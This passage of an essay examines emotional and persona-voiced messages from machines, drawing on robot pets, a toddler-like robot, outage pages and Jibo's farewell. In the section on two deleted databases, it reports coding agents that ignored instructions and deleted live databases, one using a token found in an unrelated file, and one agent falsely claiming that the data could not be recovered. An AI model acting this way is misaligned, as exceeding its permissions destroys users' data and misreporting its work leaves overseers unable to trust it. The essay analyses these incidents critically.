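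One professional warned that a person who already felt hopeless might take a refusal to mean "even the AI doesn't want to help me." A message worded as a wish, such as "I'd rather not talk about that", would confirm that impression. "I'm worn out" might be little better, since a depressed person could conclude that they had been a burden. A user suggested that the assistant could instead say that it is an AI that can make mistakes and doesn't want them to hurt the user. This wording still expresses care, but it also states a limit and gives the user a reason to look for help elsewhere.

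Tang and colleagues recruited volunteers, and only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves. Most of the example refusals in the survey came from complaints in the news or on Reddit. The study is therefore poor evidence of how often refusals hurt users, though it is good evidence of how they can.

### Moods in a robot pet

Some products have successfully used moods or immaturity on purpose. One was AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. Donath's *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?* (2018) describes how an AIBO would usually offer its paw to an owner who held out a hand, but might hesitate or ignore the gesture depending on its "mood state", which changed in response to recent events.

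An owner who said that AIBO wasn't in the mood was more or less right, because the program contained a state called a mood that influenced the robot's behaviour. The explanation didn't require the machine to feel anything. When a full server causes a delay and an assistant claims to be tired, no such state connects the tiredness to the delay.

Sony made AIBO a robotic pet partly for practical reasons. Donath reports that its lead inventor, Masahiro Fujita, thought a pet more feasible than a useful household robot because it would not need advanced language or difficult physical skills, and nobody would rely on it for anything critical. Sony also made the dog look mechanical, partly to keep expectations low so that its lifelike movements would impress people more. An assistant that sounds like a competent colleague raises expectations.

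In *Technology as Mediation*, an anthropological study of Sony's robot dog AIBO, Kubo (2007) reports that the engineers started from a design that could cope with unpredictable surroundings outside a laboratory but could not carry out complicated tasks. They therefore needed a product that people would want even without a particular use for it. Sony expected buyers to admire the technology, but owners dressed their AIBOs, made them dance, and met other owners to share them. Kubo argues that an AIBO became a member of the family through its owner's interpretations, which treated its software's unstable behavior at home as part of the dog's personality, though the same behavior would have been a defect in a tool.

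People attribute wishes to machines without much encouragement. Erdal describes a study of a family with Cozmo, a toy robot. When Cozmo failed to return a fist-bump, somebody explained that "he doesn't want to", though no message had suggested this. A persona-voiced message therefore encourages an interpretation that some people would reach on their own, at least with a toy.

In *aibo's desires and emotions*, a guide for owners of the current version, Sony still attributes its robot dog's behaviour to desires and moods, including a desire for sleep. It advises owners to put an aibo that looks dull into sleep mode or charge its battery. This suits both the character and the machine, so owners will do the right thing whether or not they believe the dog is tired. An assistant's line about having a lie-down during maintenance works in the same way, because its implied remedy matches the real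 one. But if an aibo looked dull because of a broken part, charging it would not help, and the owner might take longer to suspect a fault.

### A robot that behaves like an infant

Yamamoto, Doi and colleagues (2006), at Toshiba and other Japanese institutions, wanted people to be as patient with a household robot as they are with a small child. In *Practical Robotic Interface Innovated by Familiar Behaviors*, they reasoned that speech recognition would inevitably make mistakes at home, but that users might accept them from a robot that acted like an infant and was plainly trying to learn.

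Researchers had 28 people, some in their twenties and some in their sixties, change television channels by voice. In one version, participants spoke directly to the television. In the others they spoke to ApriAlpha, a round robot with large eyes, which repeated the channel number twice, as a toddler might. In some of these the robot also looked back and forth between the person and the television, and in the last it moved towards the television as well. The researchers made the system mishear half of the commands. Participants rated each version on scales such as cold to warm, separately for the times it heard correctly and the times it misheard.

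Participants found the robot friendlier with each added behaviour. With all three, they found it about as pleasant and approachable after a mistake as the television alone after a correct response. Mistakes affected the older participants' ratings less. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the behaviours made people accept recognition errors. That goes somewhat further than the ratings support, because people can like a robot and still choose to use the remote control instead.

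The robot's infant-like behaviour was useful as well as charming, because repeating the number it had heard showed the user what had gone wrong and when to try again. In a later demonstration, the robot detected when somebody used a remote control, asked what they had just done, and linked their answer to the command. It could even learn from a mishearing, because if it heard the Japanese word for "news" as "entrance exam", it would probably mishear the word the same way next time and the command would still work. This robot could truthfully have said it was still learning, and users could help it learn. Whether the same is true of Replika's message depends on how the system behind it works.

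How safely users can indulge an assistant's mistakes depends largely on the task. A viewer who asks for channel three and gets channel five sees the mistake at once, knows the right answer, and loses a few seconds. Someone who asks an assistant how much painkiller to give a dog may not notice a wrong answer until the animal is ill. They also can't correct the assistant as a patient parent corrects a child, because they don't know the answer themselves. Indulgence towards a source of medical advice makes users less ready to check its answers, and checking is their main protection.

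### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. When Lemkin questioned it, it replied that it had "panicked" on seeing empty results from the database. It also told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, could not recover the data, but he tried one and it worked.

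Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes. Replit would automatically keep the development database separate from the live one, make it easier to restore a project from backups, and add a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing code. These measures don't require anyone to know whether the agent panicked. For example, an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, whether or not it panics.

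The assistant's statement about the rollback, "The data cannot be recovered," was probably more dangerous than its famous remark, "I panicked," and it needed checking more. The remark about panic gave Lemkin no guidance on what to do next. The statement about the rollback was worded as a plain technical fact, and if he had believed it, he might have abandoned data that he could still restore.

It is also unclear whether the agent's claim of panic described anything real. Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments with Claude suggest that emotion-like patterns can affect how a model carries out a task, so the claim could have some basis. But nobody measured such a pattern in Replit's agent, and it made the claim after its user had demanded an explanation. Erdal's conversations show how readily a chatbot gives whatever kind of explanation a question calls for.

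A similar incident followed in April 2026, when an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took about nine seconds. Asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed when it should have checked, and that it had broken the rules it was given. News reports emphasized this "confession".

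PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the agent's confession, but he also described the technical causes. The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. The token allowed far more than its original purpose required. The hosting company, Railway, carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation and stored the backups with the data they were meant to protect. By Crane's account, at least three safeguards were missing, but a reader who knew only the confession would think the agent's carelessness was the only cause.

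Single cases like these prove that an agent can describe a failure in emotional terms and give false technical information in the same conversation. They can't show how the emotional wording affected the reader, because nobody knows how Lemkin would have reacted to a plain error message. His loud, public report of the fault is weak evidence against the prediction that mood messages discourage reports, because he had lost a database and had a large audience. Most users who read "I'm worn out today" have neither reason nor means to make such a complaint. An agent that confesses to panic also makes a better headline than one that returns an error code, so the number of famous examples is a poor guide to how often agents talk this way.

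### Outages and farewells

Companies usually announce outages in technical terms, as OpenAI did on 3 September 2026. But two well-known earlier notices used a character's voice, and both also gave the cause.

In early 2023, when too many people were using ChatGPT, visitors saw a page headed "ChatGPT is at capacity right now". Below the heading, OpenAI displayed a short text about the service's status in the style of a rap, a poem or a pirate's speech, sometimes with ChatGPT as the speaker. Visitors who ignored this text could still learn the cause from the heading and ask to be notified when the service was available again. The humour may have irritated people who saw it repeatedly, which would be consistent with Google's advice against humour in outage messages, but it was unlikely to mislead them about the fault.

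In 2019, Jibo, a small household robot with a chatty personality, told its owners that the servers it needed to work would soon be turned off. It said that it had enjoyed their time together, thanked them for having it around, and then danced. The robot claimed a feeling, but it also told owners the technical cause and gave them no reason to think that waiting would help.

Jibo's farewell did not mention the company that made it or say who would turn off the servers. The company had sold off its assets, and an owner who wanted to complain or ask what would happen to an expensive robot needed to know that more than they needed the robot's dance.
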